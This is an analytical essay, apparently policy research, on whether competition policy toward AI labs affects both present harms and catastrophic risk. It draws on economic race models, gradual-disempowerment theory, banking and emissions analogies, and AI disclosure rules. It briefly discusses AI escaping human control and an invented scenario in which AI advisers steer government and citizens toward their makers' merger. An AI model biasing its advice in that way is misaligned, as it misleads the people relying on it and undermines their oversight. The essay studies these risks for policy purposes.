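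The argument is stronger on why the two sides might campaign together than on what changing the market would achieve. Market concentration differs from unaccountable power. A lab with 2 per cent of the market could train a dangerous model in secret, and splitting a large lab in two would produce two boards that are not accountable to anyone outside. Stopping research towards AGI would also leave today's hiring software on sale. Researchers in a broad alliance may hesitate to say things that their allies would find strange.

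Even so, many people who prioritize catastrophic risk have come to share Futerman's worry. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, urged the effective altruism movement to look beyond traditional AI safety to neglected problems, including the concentration of power in human hands. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It warns about coups and secret loyalties. It also warns that a company could become too rich for any government to restrain, and that people could lose the ability to understand what is happening. Each of these developments would make the others easier.

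80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented story about a merger. An American company called Apex AI automates its own research and pulls ahead. The US government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council, on which Apex holds three of the nine seats. Apex then wants to merge with a rival, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. But the council relies on economic models that run on Apex's systems, and these predict that China will overtake the United States if the merger fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers get the same answer, because Apex or Paradox made those too, and the proposal to block the merger is quietly dropped.

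An antitrust lawyer would recognise most of this story. A supplier controls something that everyone needs, uses it to favour its own interests, and becomes too powerful to regulate. With advanced AI, that power might last longer. No company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income, but 80,000 Hours thinks it possible, though speculative, that a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than everyone else until it owned nearly everything.

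The proposed remedies overlap as well. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best models widely when this is safe, building data centres in democracies other than the United States, and writing government contracts so that no single party gains too much influence. The first resembles a non-discrimination rule with an added safety condition.

Some people in AI safety go further and rank concentration above misalignment. They argue that misalignment leads to disaster only if a system has the wrong goals and is powerful enough to resist correction, while concentration requires only that companies make ordinary business decisions and grow faster than governments can respond. Solving alignment would not help, because a perfectly obedient AI is an ideal tool for somebody who wants control. The public might also react too late. When Americans turned against Standard Oil's monopoly, employers still needed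 workers, and workers could strike. If AI puts most people out of work, they may become alarmed just as they lose that leverage.

The point about obedient AI is strong, and it gives alignment researchers a good reason to care who owns the systems they make safe. The claim that concentration needs fewer conditions is weaker, since even a few conditions can be unlikely to all be met. For example, rivalry between the United States and China might stop any one group from getting far enough ahead.

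A more awkward problem for premise 2 is that concentration might make some catastrophes less likely, as 80,000 Hours admits. A developer with no rivals would feel no pressure to neglect safety. If only one organisation had AI that could help design a biological weapon, fewer people could misuse it. Anyone who thinks AI will make attacks much easier than defence may therefore want fewer companies to have the best models.

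80,000 Hours replies that the struggle to become the only developer could be very dangerous, because nobody would want to lose it. Regulation and international agreements could also reduce these risks without giving one group so much power. The organisation is still unsure whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall. Premise 2 is therefore well supported for one kind of catastrophe, permanent rule by a few people, but for misuse and loss of control it depends partly on how competition affects a developer's caution.

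### A catastrophe that competition causes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no monopolist, coup or AI that tries to seize power. In the paper's account, economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these institutions can't function without people. Most consumers can afford coffee because somebody pays them to work, and labour has received about 60 per cent of US output for more than a century. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army.

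If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, people might keep their votes, but institutions would lose a practical reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI. If one freight company has a manager approve every contract while another lets an AI sign contracts within seconds, customers move to the faster company. The slower one has to copy it or close, even if its owners want to keep people in charge. Governments face similar pressure from other countries, particularly in defence.

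People might not notice much at first. In the milder version, everyone gets richer as the economy grows, but humans gradually lose control over what it produces. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, but the state would no longer rely on their taxes.

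Breaking up the AI companies would not prevent any of this. Twenty freight companies feel at least as much pressure to automate as two, and 20 competing AI suppliers would probably charge them less for the technology than a single supplier would. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes gradual loss of control as something many actors cause together. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come later, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure that people can still meet their needs.

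The example of the freight companies is also a problem for premise 1. Job losses are a present harm, and employers often replace staff because their competitors are doing so. Here a present harm and a catastrophe share a cause in the market, as the bridging claim requires, but that cause is competition, which antimonopoly policy tries to increase. The natural remedies are rules that bind all competitors equally, so that no company loses business by keeping people in charge.

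Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such rules, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions and taxes on revenue from AI. They expect these rules to delay the process at best. The more a rule cuts into companies' profits, the harder they will try to get round it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues offer no easy way out in the abstract, and in the summary that follows it they state that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" to stop the process.

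All of this is theory, supported by comparisons with oil states and earlier changes in technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for describing uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual disempowerment of people. The two might be hard to reconcile, because AI companies currently need customers with wages, reliable courts and a working electricity grid, which a society in serious decline might not provide. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI-run businesses could increasingly buy from one another. Nobody has seen an economy like that, so neither position has been tested.

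Defenders of the antimonopoly approach reply first that their programme involves more than increasing competition. Narechania and Sitaraman also want public services and cooperatives, whose managers work for users instead of shareholders. This would help where such organisations have loyal members or public funding, but a cooperative freight company would still lose customers to a faster rival.

The better reply concerns politics, and Kulveit and colleagues provide the evidence for it themselves. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If so, a legislature facing a few enormous AI companies may never pass a tax on AI or require human oversight. Limiting the size of those companies would not stop the slide by itself, but it could keep the government strong enough to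 act.

This reply gives the adviser a more modest claim, that market structure matters because it affects whether other laws can pass. Even that claim is limited, because smaller companies can lobby together. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, political scientists have found that trade associations have an outsized influence on politics, just as individual companies do. Breaking up American companies also wouldn't reduce the pressure from other countries, which would still have their own reasons to automate first.

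## Does competition make AI firms more careful or less?

The third premise of the bridging claim is that one change to the market would reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk. Antimonopoly writers usually want more competition, so the premise depends on how rivals affect a company's caution. Economists who published models of this in 2026 reached different conclusions, mainly because they studied different kinds of failure. A company may lose customers to a rival if its chatbot misleads them, whereas losing control of a superhuman system may destroy both the company and its rivals.

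### Failures that cost a company its customers

Suppose several travel agencies run their customer-service chatbots on the same company's language model. One chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models who pays to prevent such accidents. The company first decides how much safety training to give its language model, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency decides how much further training to pay for, and the agencies compete for customers.

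Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because some of the profit an agency gains from a safer chatbot is taken from its rivals. In Tsoy's equations, if two agencies offer services halfway between unrelated and identical, an improvement that adds $4 to one agency's profit takes $1 from the other, so the industry gains $3. With five such agencies, an improvement that adds $7 to one agency's profit takes $1 from each of the other four, so the industry again gains $3. The agency bases its spending on its own $7 gain rather than the industry's $3.

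Tsoy compares competing agencies with the same number of agencies acting together, so the result does not show that more agencies would mean safer chatbots. When new agencies enter, each one sells less and so earns less from making its chatbot safer. On the same assumptions, going from two agencies to five cuts that reward by nearly a third. Stronger competition can therefore lower total spending on safety. With enough agencies, the provider may make up the difference, because its training improves all their chatbots at once.

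The provider may also spend too little. For example, safety training might cost it $6 million and be worth $1 million to each of ten agencies. The industry would gain $4 million, but if the provider can recover only half the benefit through higher fees, it gets back $5 million and loses $1 million. The agencies would be willing to cover that loss together, but each bargains alone, after the provider has decided what to spend, so none offers.

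Neither result shows that anyone spends enough on safety. The agencies count only accidents that cost them sales or fines, and a vendor of hiring software may pay nothing for wrongly rejecting an applicant. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm to consumers. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk because the model covers smaller errors that become steadily rarer as developers add training data.

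*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Making a chatbot safer is hard to separate from making it a better product, so fierce competition should encourage a good deal of this kind of safety work. But the paper argues that frontier labs neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

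Competition also affects when companies release a product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) imagine two companies in *AI Safety and Competition* that can each release an AI system now or test it first. An early release shows whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the company can withdraw it only after it has done serious harm, and pays for only part of that harm. Releasing first also wins a larger market share. Both companies may therefore release early even when both would earn more by waiting.

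This race is more likely when the two systems are similar. A head start is worth most if both products turn out to be safe, because a company whose rival has to withdraw has no competitor to stay ahead of. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. But if testing reveals little, similarity can also lead each company to wait for the other to release first, so it can learn from the other's accidents. Choi and colleagues find that as the danger rises, the companies go from releasing too early to holding back too much, judged by their joint profit. When the danger is high enough, they wait whether or not they compete.

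All this depends on being able to withdraw a bad product. An employer can switch off biased hiring software, but nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control.

### A catastrophe that every company shares

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI brings disaster but slows the firm down. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

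The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose AGI is worth $10 billion to the firm that builds it first, and a catastrophe would cost every firm $30 billion. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the winner can expect to gain $8 billion and lose $6 billion, so building AGI is worthwhile. At 30 per cent it can expect to gain $7 billion and lose $9 billion, and a firm with no rivals would not build it. A firm whose rival will build AGI anyway faces the $9 billion expected loss whatever it does, but joining the race also gives it an even chance at the $7 billion. It would join even if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 30 to almost 40 per cent. Here, the critical market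 size is the number of firms at which the race pushes the risk past 25 per cent.

Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in development, since limits on every firm would remove the pressure to keep up. In this model, even a completely selfish company could sincerely want regulation, whereas Barrett called the executives' requests misdirection.

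*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which rivals undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm can pursue both speed and safety. They therefore don't conclude that governments should simply cut the labs' access to money and chips. Mergers, a cautious public competitor, and ways for a firm to bind itself to going slowly could help in some circumstances. Mergers would leave fewer companies in the market, which is almost the opposite of what an antimonopoly programme would do.

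### How much faster rivals would go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the race between AI labs. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. At full speed, with half the computing power going to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, the period lasts 18 months.

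Waiting reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. It also costs a lab money and perhaps its lead. Gan works out how much danger an extra month must remove before a racing lab will accept the delay:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values money that arrives a month later. *κ* measures how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize for leadership. *π* is the prize's share of what the whole industry would be worth if it survived. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5.

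1. Arriving a month sooner is worth 0.25 per cent to a lab because it gets its money earlier, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of winning the prize improve. Together that is 2.75 per cent.
2. A lab that waits alone removes only a third as much danger as all three would by waiting together, because the other two carry on.
3. The lab therefore waits only if a month's delay by all three would remove three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

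The formula gives the same answer, since 3 × 0.25 per cent is 0.75 per cent and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 is 7.5 per cent. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses a lead. The labs then accept a month's delay if it removes just 0.25 per cent.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period. In terms of probability, if the chance of catastrophe were 75 per cent, racing labs would accept a month's delay only if it cut that chance to about 73 per cent, while labs under a common rule would accept the delay if it cut the chance to 74.94 per cent.

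With two labs and everything else unchanged, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 per cent plus 0.075 × 1 × 0.5, or 4.25 per cent. That is about half the figure for three labs, but still 17 times the figure under a common rule. Gan's own result for two labs is higher, at 5.0 per cent, because he lets *π* rise to 0.6. The prize makes up more of the industry's total value when there are fewer labs.

| Labs in Gan's baseline | Danger a month's delay must remove | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
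|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Two racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A single lab would behave like labs under a common rule, because only *r* remains in the formula when *N* is 1. In the table, Gan assumes that an extra lab adds no danger unless it changes how fast the labs go. When he instead assumes that each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises as the number of labs goes from one to five in every case he calculates.

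The gap between 75 and 5.8 per cent depends on an almost complete halt to capability research under the common rule. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 per cent. Gan also runs a milder case, in which a common rule lowers the risk from 25 per cent under racing to 3.8 per cent.

All these figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He calculates how large the reward for speed would have to be to produce such a race. His model cannot show that real labs race this hard, because he assumed that pace.

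The calculation also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because no value of *κ* then reproduces the assumed speed, though labs might still race. Gan cites AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, which are only 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that a full-speed race should be more dangerous than these general estimates suggest. That is reasonable, but it means the results apply best to people who already think the danger is considerable.

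Within those limits, Gan's results are discouraging for a lab that wants to set an example. If one of the three labs cut its research to the common-rule level, its rivals would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as binding all three labs would achieve. Requiring every lab to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety would lower the risk slightly more, to 53.6 per cent, but the labs would respond by racing faster. For similar reasons, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

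### Easier switching and open research

Gan's formula also suggests that a market reform could reduce risk without changing the number of labs. If customers could easily switch to a better model that arrives later, a head start would matter less, which in the formula means a lower *κ*. Halving *κ* would cut capability research to 8 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

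The interoperability rules that Narechania and Sitaraman recommend might have this effect. They would also make it easier for an employer to leave a vendor whose software proved biased. Of the changes these models describe, easier switching is the most likely to lower both kinds of risk. But nobody has measured how much such rules would lower *κ*. If the first lab to automate its own research could use that advantage to stay ahead, customers might never have a better model to switch to. And in Tsoy's results, companies may at first spend less on safety as products become closer substitutes, and spend more only once the products are very similar.

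Complete openness slows the race even more in Gan's model. If every lab publishes each finding about capabilities immediately, all the labs work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead. One lab's extra research brings everybody's arrival forward a little and adds to everybody's danger in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs a small gain in time against the full danger that comes with it, as labs under a common rule do. Research falls to the same 0.06 per cent, without anyone setting a limit.

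This result is surprising because people usually expect open research to speed up AI development. It holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that delays publication for six months has a six-month head start, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can read the findings. He treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his model omits the danger that someone uses published findings to build a weapon. Anyone who fears such weapons more than loss of control has little reason to want complete openness.

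### When two rivals hold back

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't reward a rival for waiting or punish it for racing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than a company's full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced company goes beyond what safety research can handle.

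Whether the companies hold back depends on how dangerous it would be to race. Fudenberg and Koh combine the danger into one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they cannot sustain a lasting agreement to go slowly.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, always racing no longer makes sense for either company, and pacing can hold.
- Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing can last.

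In these expressions, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of a company's full speed, *α* is how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* is how fast it shrinks with its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and safety research moves at half of full speed, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The companies would then hold back at much lower levels of danger, because they give up less by waiting when safety research moves nearly as fast as they can.

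In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Both would be better off if both paced, but a company that expects its rival to race regardless will race too. Pacing lasts if each company expects its rival to pace as well, and to resume racing if it catches the company cheating.

Companies can get away with cheating more easily when they can hide their best models. Suppose a company's new capabilities stay secret for six months, and safety research moves at half speed. A company that secretly stops pacing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it may never catch up. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if secrecy is brief enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten it by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal research.

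Fudenberg and Koh's results give more reason for hope than Gan's about what companies might do voluntarily, but they apply to only two companies, which agree on how dangerous racing is. Real labs disagree about the danger, and one that thinks catastrophe is nearly impossible has little reason to hold back, whatever its rival believes. Fudenberg and Koh also don't test what happens when a third company enters, which is what a regulator would most want to know before breaking up a large lab.

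### What happened in other industries

New York State's car emissions tests are something close to an experiment on competition and honesty. The state licenses private garages to run the tests, and drivers can choose any of them. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 of these garages and found that those with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

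Bennett and colleagues used a change in the testing method to check whether those areas just had cleaner cars. Mechanics can easily fake the tailpipe test used for cars built before 1996, for example by testing a clean car in place of a dirty one. From 2004 the state tested newer cars through their onboard computers instead. Competition made garages significantly more lenient with the cars whose results were easiest to fake, which differences in the local cars would be unlikely to explain.

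Each additional rival, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time. New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, apparently because they had few regular customers and badly needed more. Garages with many competitors were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition for customers works against the public because the customer wants a pass and other people breathe the fumes.

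Biased hiring software resembles this in that the employer chooses the vendor but the applicant bears the harm, so having more vendors might just make them more willing to give employers what they want. The parallel is imperfect because drivers know how a pass benefits them, whereas an employer gains nothing from bias itself and may not know about it.

A study of carmakers, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, similarly linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from. But companies that stop competing do not necessarily become safer, because they can agree to cut corners together. Three German carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that held a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust.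 Smaller tanks left more room in the boot, which customers liked, but the cars emitted more nitrogen oxides.

Banking is a closer match for catastrophic risk, since a bank's failure can hurt people far beyond its shareholders. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, wanted to explain why serious trouble appeared in American banking only in the early 1980s, although the government had insured deposits for about 50 years. Insurance had always given banks a reason to gamble, because depositors had no need to watch what banks did with their money. Keeley argued that a bank protected from competition had a valuable licence, or charter, to lose if it failed, and that as competition grew, charters lost value and banks had less reason to be careful. An earlier version of the paper (1988) tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

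Keeley found that as charters lost value, banks took more risk. Later studies of that link have given mixed results, and economists still argue about how it works. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks respond to lower profits by making safer loans, because they are closer to failure. The banking system still becomes less stable because lower profits leave banks with less to absorb losses, so a company can become more careful and still be more fragile.

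If the same applies to AI, a lab with secure profits would have more to lose from a disaster than one struggling to survive. But neither the garages nor the banks were racing towards something that could end their industry. A bank that fails usually leaves its competitors in business, and there is no prize for being the first to lend.

There is very little direct evidence about AI firms. Bennett and colleagues could compare thousands of garages with few and many rivals, but there is only one frontier AI industry to study, and almost everything else about it has changed along with the number of labs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points to labs that closed their safety teams, and other writers cite rushed tests. These cases are consistent with a race, but a company might close a safety team or rush tests for other reasons. Several leading developers have voluntarily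 adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence that these work over the long term.

Choi and colleagues looked at reports on foundation models by competition authorities in Britain, France, Portugal and Japan, and found that none had systematically examined how competition affects AI safety.

### Separating DeepMind from Google

The effects of a break-up depend heavily on its details. For example, some economists and campaigners have suggested separating DeepMind from Google, which bought the British AI lab in 2014 and merged it with its other main lab, Google Brain, in 2023. The regulator's adviser might like the idea because it would reduce the power of a company that has its own products at every layer of AI, from chips to applications.

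AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* gives a reason to think it could also make a catastrophe less likely. Horizontal integration joins competitors, such as two labs that both train frontier models. Vertical integration joins stages of the supply chain, such as a lab and the data centres it uses. AI Impacts argues that slowing AI is easiest with a lot of horizontal integration and little vertical integration. If each stage were controlled by a single, separate company, any one of them could refuse to continue when development became too dangerous, and the others would be unable to replace it.

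Separating DeepMind from Google would reduce vertical integration. Google could then refuse to rent its data centres to a lab it considered reckless. But Google has competitors in cloud computing, so DeepMind could probably rent from one of them, and Google would lose a customer.

The effect on the race depends mostly on whether Google relies on DeepMind's models or starts another frontier lab, which would add a competitor. Google has a strong reason to start one, since its search engine and other products increasingly depend on AI. In Gan's baseline, going from three labs to four raises the danger that a month's delay must remove, from 8.3 to 10.6 per cent, and raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent.

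Even without a new lab, the separation could make DeepMind less patient. It now belongs to a company with a very profitable advertising business, but on its own it would have to make its money from AI, so winning the commercial prize would matter more to it. In Gan's model, if the prize rose from half to three-quarters of the industry's value, all three labs would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would again reach 81 per cent. That overstates the effect of changing one company, but Keeley's theory about protected banks leads to the same worry. But DeepMind might also have less money and computing power without Google, which would slow it down. The models cannot show which effect would be larger.

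Separating DeepMind from Google would probably change present harms little. DeepMind could sell its models to Google's competitors on equal terms, which would help start-ups. But Tsoy's results suggest that DeepMind might do less safety training. Google now keeps the whole benefit when that training improves Google's products, whereas a separate DeepMind would have to bargain for a share.

The breakup most likely to reduce catastrophic risk would separate DeepMind from Google and bar Google from building another frontier lab. That would require a competition authority to keep one of the world's strongest competitors out of the market.

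## Can disclosure, insurance, audits and consumer law reach catastrophic harm?

The regulator could also leave Google and DeepMind together and make carelessness more expensive for them. Tools that do this don't change the number of competitors, so she could use them without first determining whether competition makes labs more or less careful.

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the general case for such tools. They consider insurance, audits, procurement and investors' background checks, which can all turn a risk from AI into a financial risk for the company that creates it. They describe the company's decision with a formula:

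*RAV* = *E* − *λ* × *σ*

Here *E* is the average profit the company expects from a project, *σ* is how widely that profit might vary, and *λ* is how much the company dislikes the variation. *RAV*, the risk-adjusted value, is what the project is worth to the company after allowing for risk. Suppose a vendor expects to make $10 million from hiring software, *σ* is $4 million because a court might award damages, and *λ* is 0.5. The project is then worth $8 million. An outside audit that cost $500,000 and halved *σ* would raise that to $8.5 million, so the vendor would pay for the audit voluntarily.

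However, the calculation includes only the vendor's own money. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that *E* leaves out externalities, such as a rejected applicant's lost wages, unless somebody adds them. They don't believe market forces alone can protect society. The law has to make companies bear other people's losses, and that gets harder when the losses exceed everything a company owns.

### Disclosure to investors

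In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) contrast two accounts of AI risk. In one, a superintelligence escapes human control. In the other, AI is a commercial technology, and its dangers come from companies that chase profit and market share. Strauss, an economist, and O'Reilly, a technology publisher, think only the second belongs in company filings. They would begin public oversight with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already decides what companies must tell investors.

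Companies under SEC rules publish annual and quarterly reports, and announce some important events within four business days. They must disclose a fact if it is "material", meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may or may not happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, propose to copy a 2023 rule on cyberattacks, under which companies announce each material attack and describe every year how they manage the risk. The AI version would cover events such as systematic model failures and errors that oblige a company to compensate many customers. It would work in three steps:

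1. A company learns something about its AI that investors would want to know, and publishes it.
2. Investors who now think the company riskier sell their shares or demand a higher return on new money.
3. Capital becomes more expensive for the company, which gives its managers a reason to reduce the risk.

The cyberattack rule seems to have worked. Strauss and colleagues report that companies now disclose attacks sooner and in more comparable terms, and appear to spend more on preventing them, though the researchers also credit the SEC's enforcement. Disclosure about AI is much poorer. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 event announcements about AI that US companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all concerned business matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results.

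In the earlier *AI regulation* (O'Reilly, 2025), O'Reilly suggests that companies publish more useful figures: their total spending on safety, how often people try to get around their safeguards, and how often those attempts succeed. He suspects that investors who read these figures would provide far more oversight than a central auditing agency could.

For ordinary harms, disclosure to investors depends on whether another law makes the company pay for the harm. A publicly traded vendor would have to tell investors about a discrimination case that might cost it a large sum. But if its software wrongly rejected thousands of people who never found out, the flaw might cost the vendor nothing, and investors would have little reason to care.

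Catastrophic risk easily passes the legal test for disclosure. A 1 per cent chance of destroying a company worth $1 trillion is an expected loss of $10 billion, which any investor would consider important. But nobody can verify the 1 per cent estimate, so the company can only publish a general warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodies the problem with a mock risk factor about the collapse of civilisation.

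Anthropic had to disclose its risks for its share sale, and its October 2026 filing contains about 94 pages of them, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. One is that its models act in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. When trading began on 19 November, the shares opened 34 per cent above the price Anthropic had set.

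Investors may have understood the filing and still had little reason to sell. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Investors can punish a company for a danger to its own profits by selling its shares, but selling doesn't protect them from a danger to the whole world, even if they buy shares in a supermarket instead.

### Who would act on what Anthropic discloses

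In 2025 Strauss and O'Reilly complained that OpenAI and Anthropic avoided SEC reporting because they were private companies. The 2012 JOBS Act had made it easier to stay private by raising the reporting threshold from 500 to 2,000 shareholders. The complaint no longer applies to Anthropic now that it has listed, but its listing has also shown how little shareholders may be able to do with the information.

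Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters, while all the ordinary shares together carry 49.9 per cent. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share decides the election of the other three. Public shareholders therefore couldn't replace a single director, even if the safety disclosures convinced all of them that Anthropic was reckless.

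Shareholders could sell their shares. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. The share sale brought in about $80 billion more. Unless its revenue grows enough to cover the rest, Anthropic will have to raise more money, and a low share price would make that expensive. This gives shareholders some influence, but they might use it to demand speed, because those who bought for growth lose money when the company delays a model for another three months of tests.

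Someone who fears catastrophe may therefore be glad that the founders can ignore shareholders. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But the arrangement protects the founders whether or not they are cautious. The trustees are best placed to intervene because they can replace most of the board, but thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trustees.

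Shareholders can know about a problem and still be unable to force a change. At Meta, which its founder controls, activist shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. This legal bill changed the company's costs, which shareholders had failed to do, and that suggests the most important readers of a safety disclosure may be people who can sue.

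### Liability for more than a company owns

A company that must pay for the damage it does has a reason to prevent it, but that reason weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Take a firm worth $1 trillion, slightly less than Anthropic's value at its offer price. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that its systems will cause $10 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 billion. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1 per cent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Spending $30 billion on a safeguard that removed the danger would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the firm.

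Stricter law can't close this gap. Even if a court could award twice the damages, the firm would lose only the $1 trillion it has. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". The problem disappears when the harm is small enough for the firm to pay in full. If the possible damage were $100 million, the firm's expected loss would equal society's, $1 million. Liability can therefore work well for biased hiring software, provided the applicants can prove what happened.

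Liability also fails when a large harm is spread thinly. In 2024 the legal scholar Noam Kolt argued that AI companies have little incentive to install safeguards against diffuse harms because those harms fall on other people. He feared, for example, that systems used by millions of people could subtly manipulate a society's values. Each user might be harmed too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and none could easily show which of their opinions a chatbot had changed. This matters if catastrophe comes slowly, through many small harms that weaken a society, because no single claim would be large enough to alert the company to the total harm.

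### What an insurer could add

Insurance might help, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will try to prevent them. Moreira Tomei and colleagues recount that when insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, owners put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. An AI insurer could likewise inspect labs, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover any that ignored its safety rules. But insurance could also make things worse through moral hazard, because a company that knows somebody else will pay may take less care.

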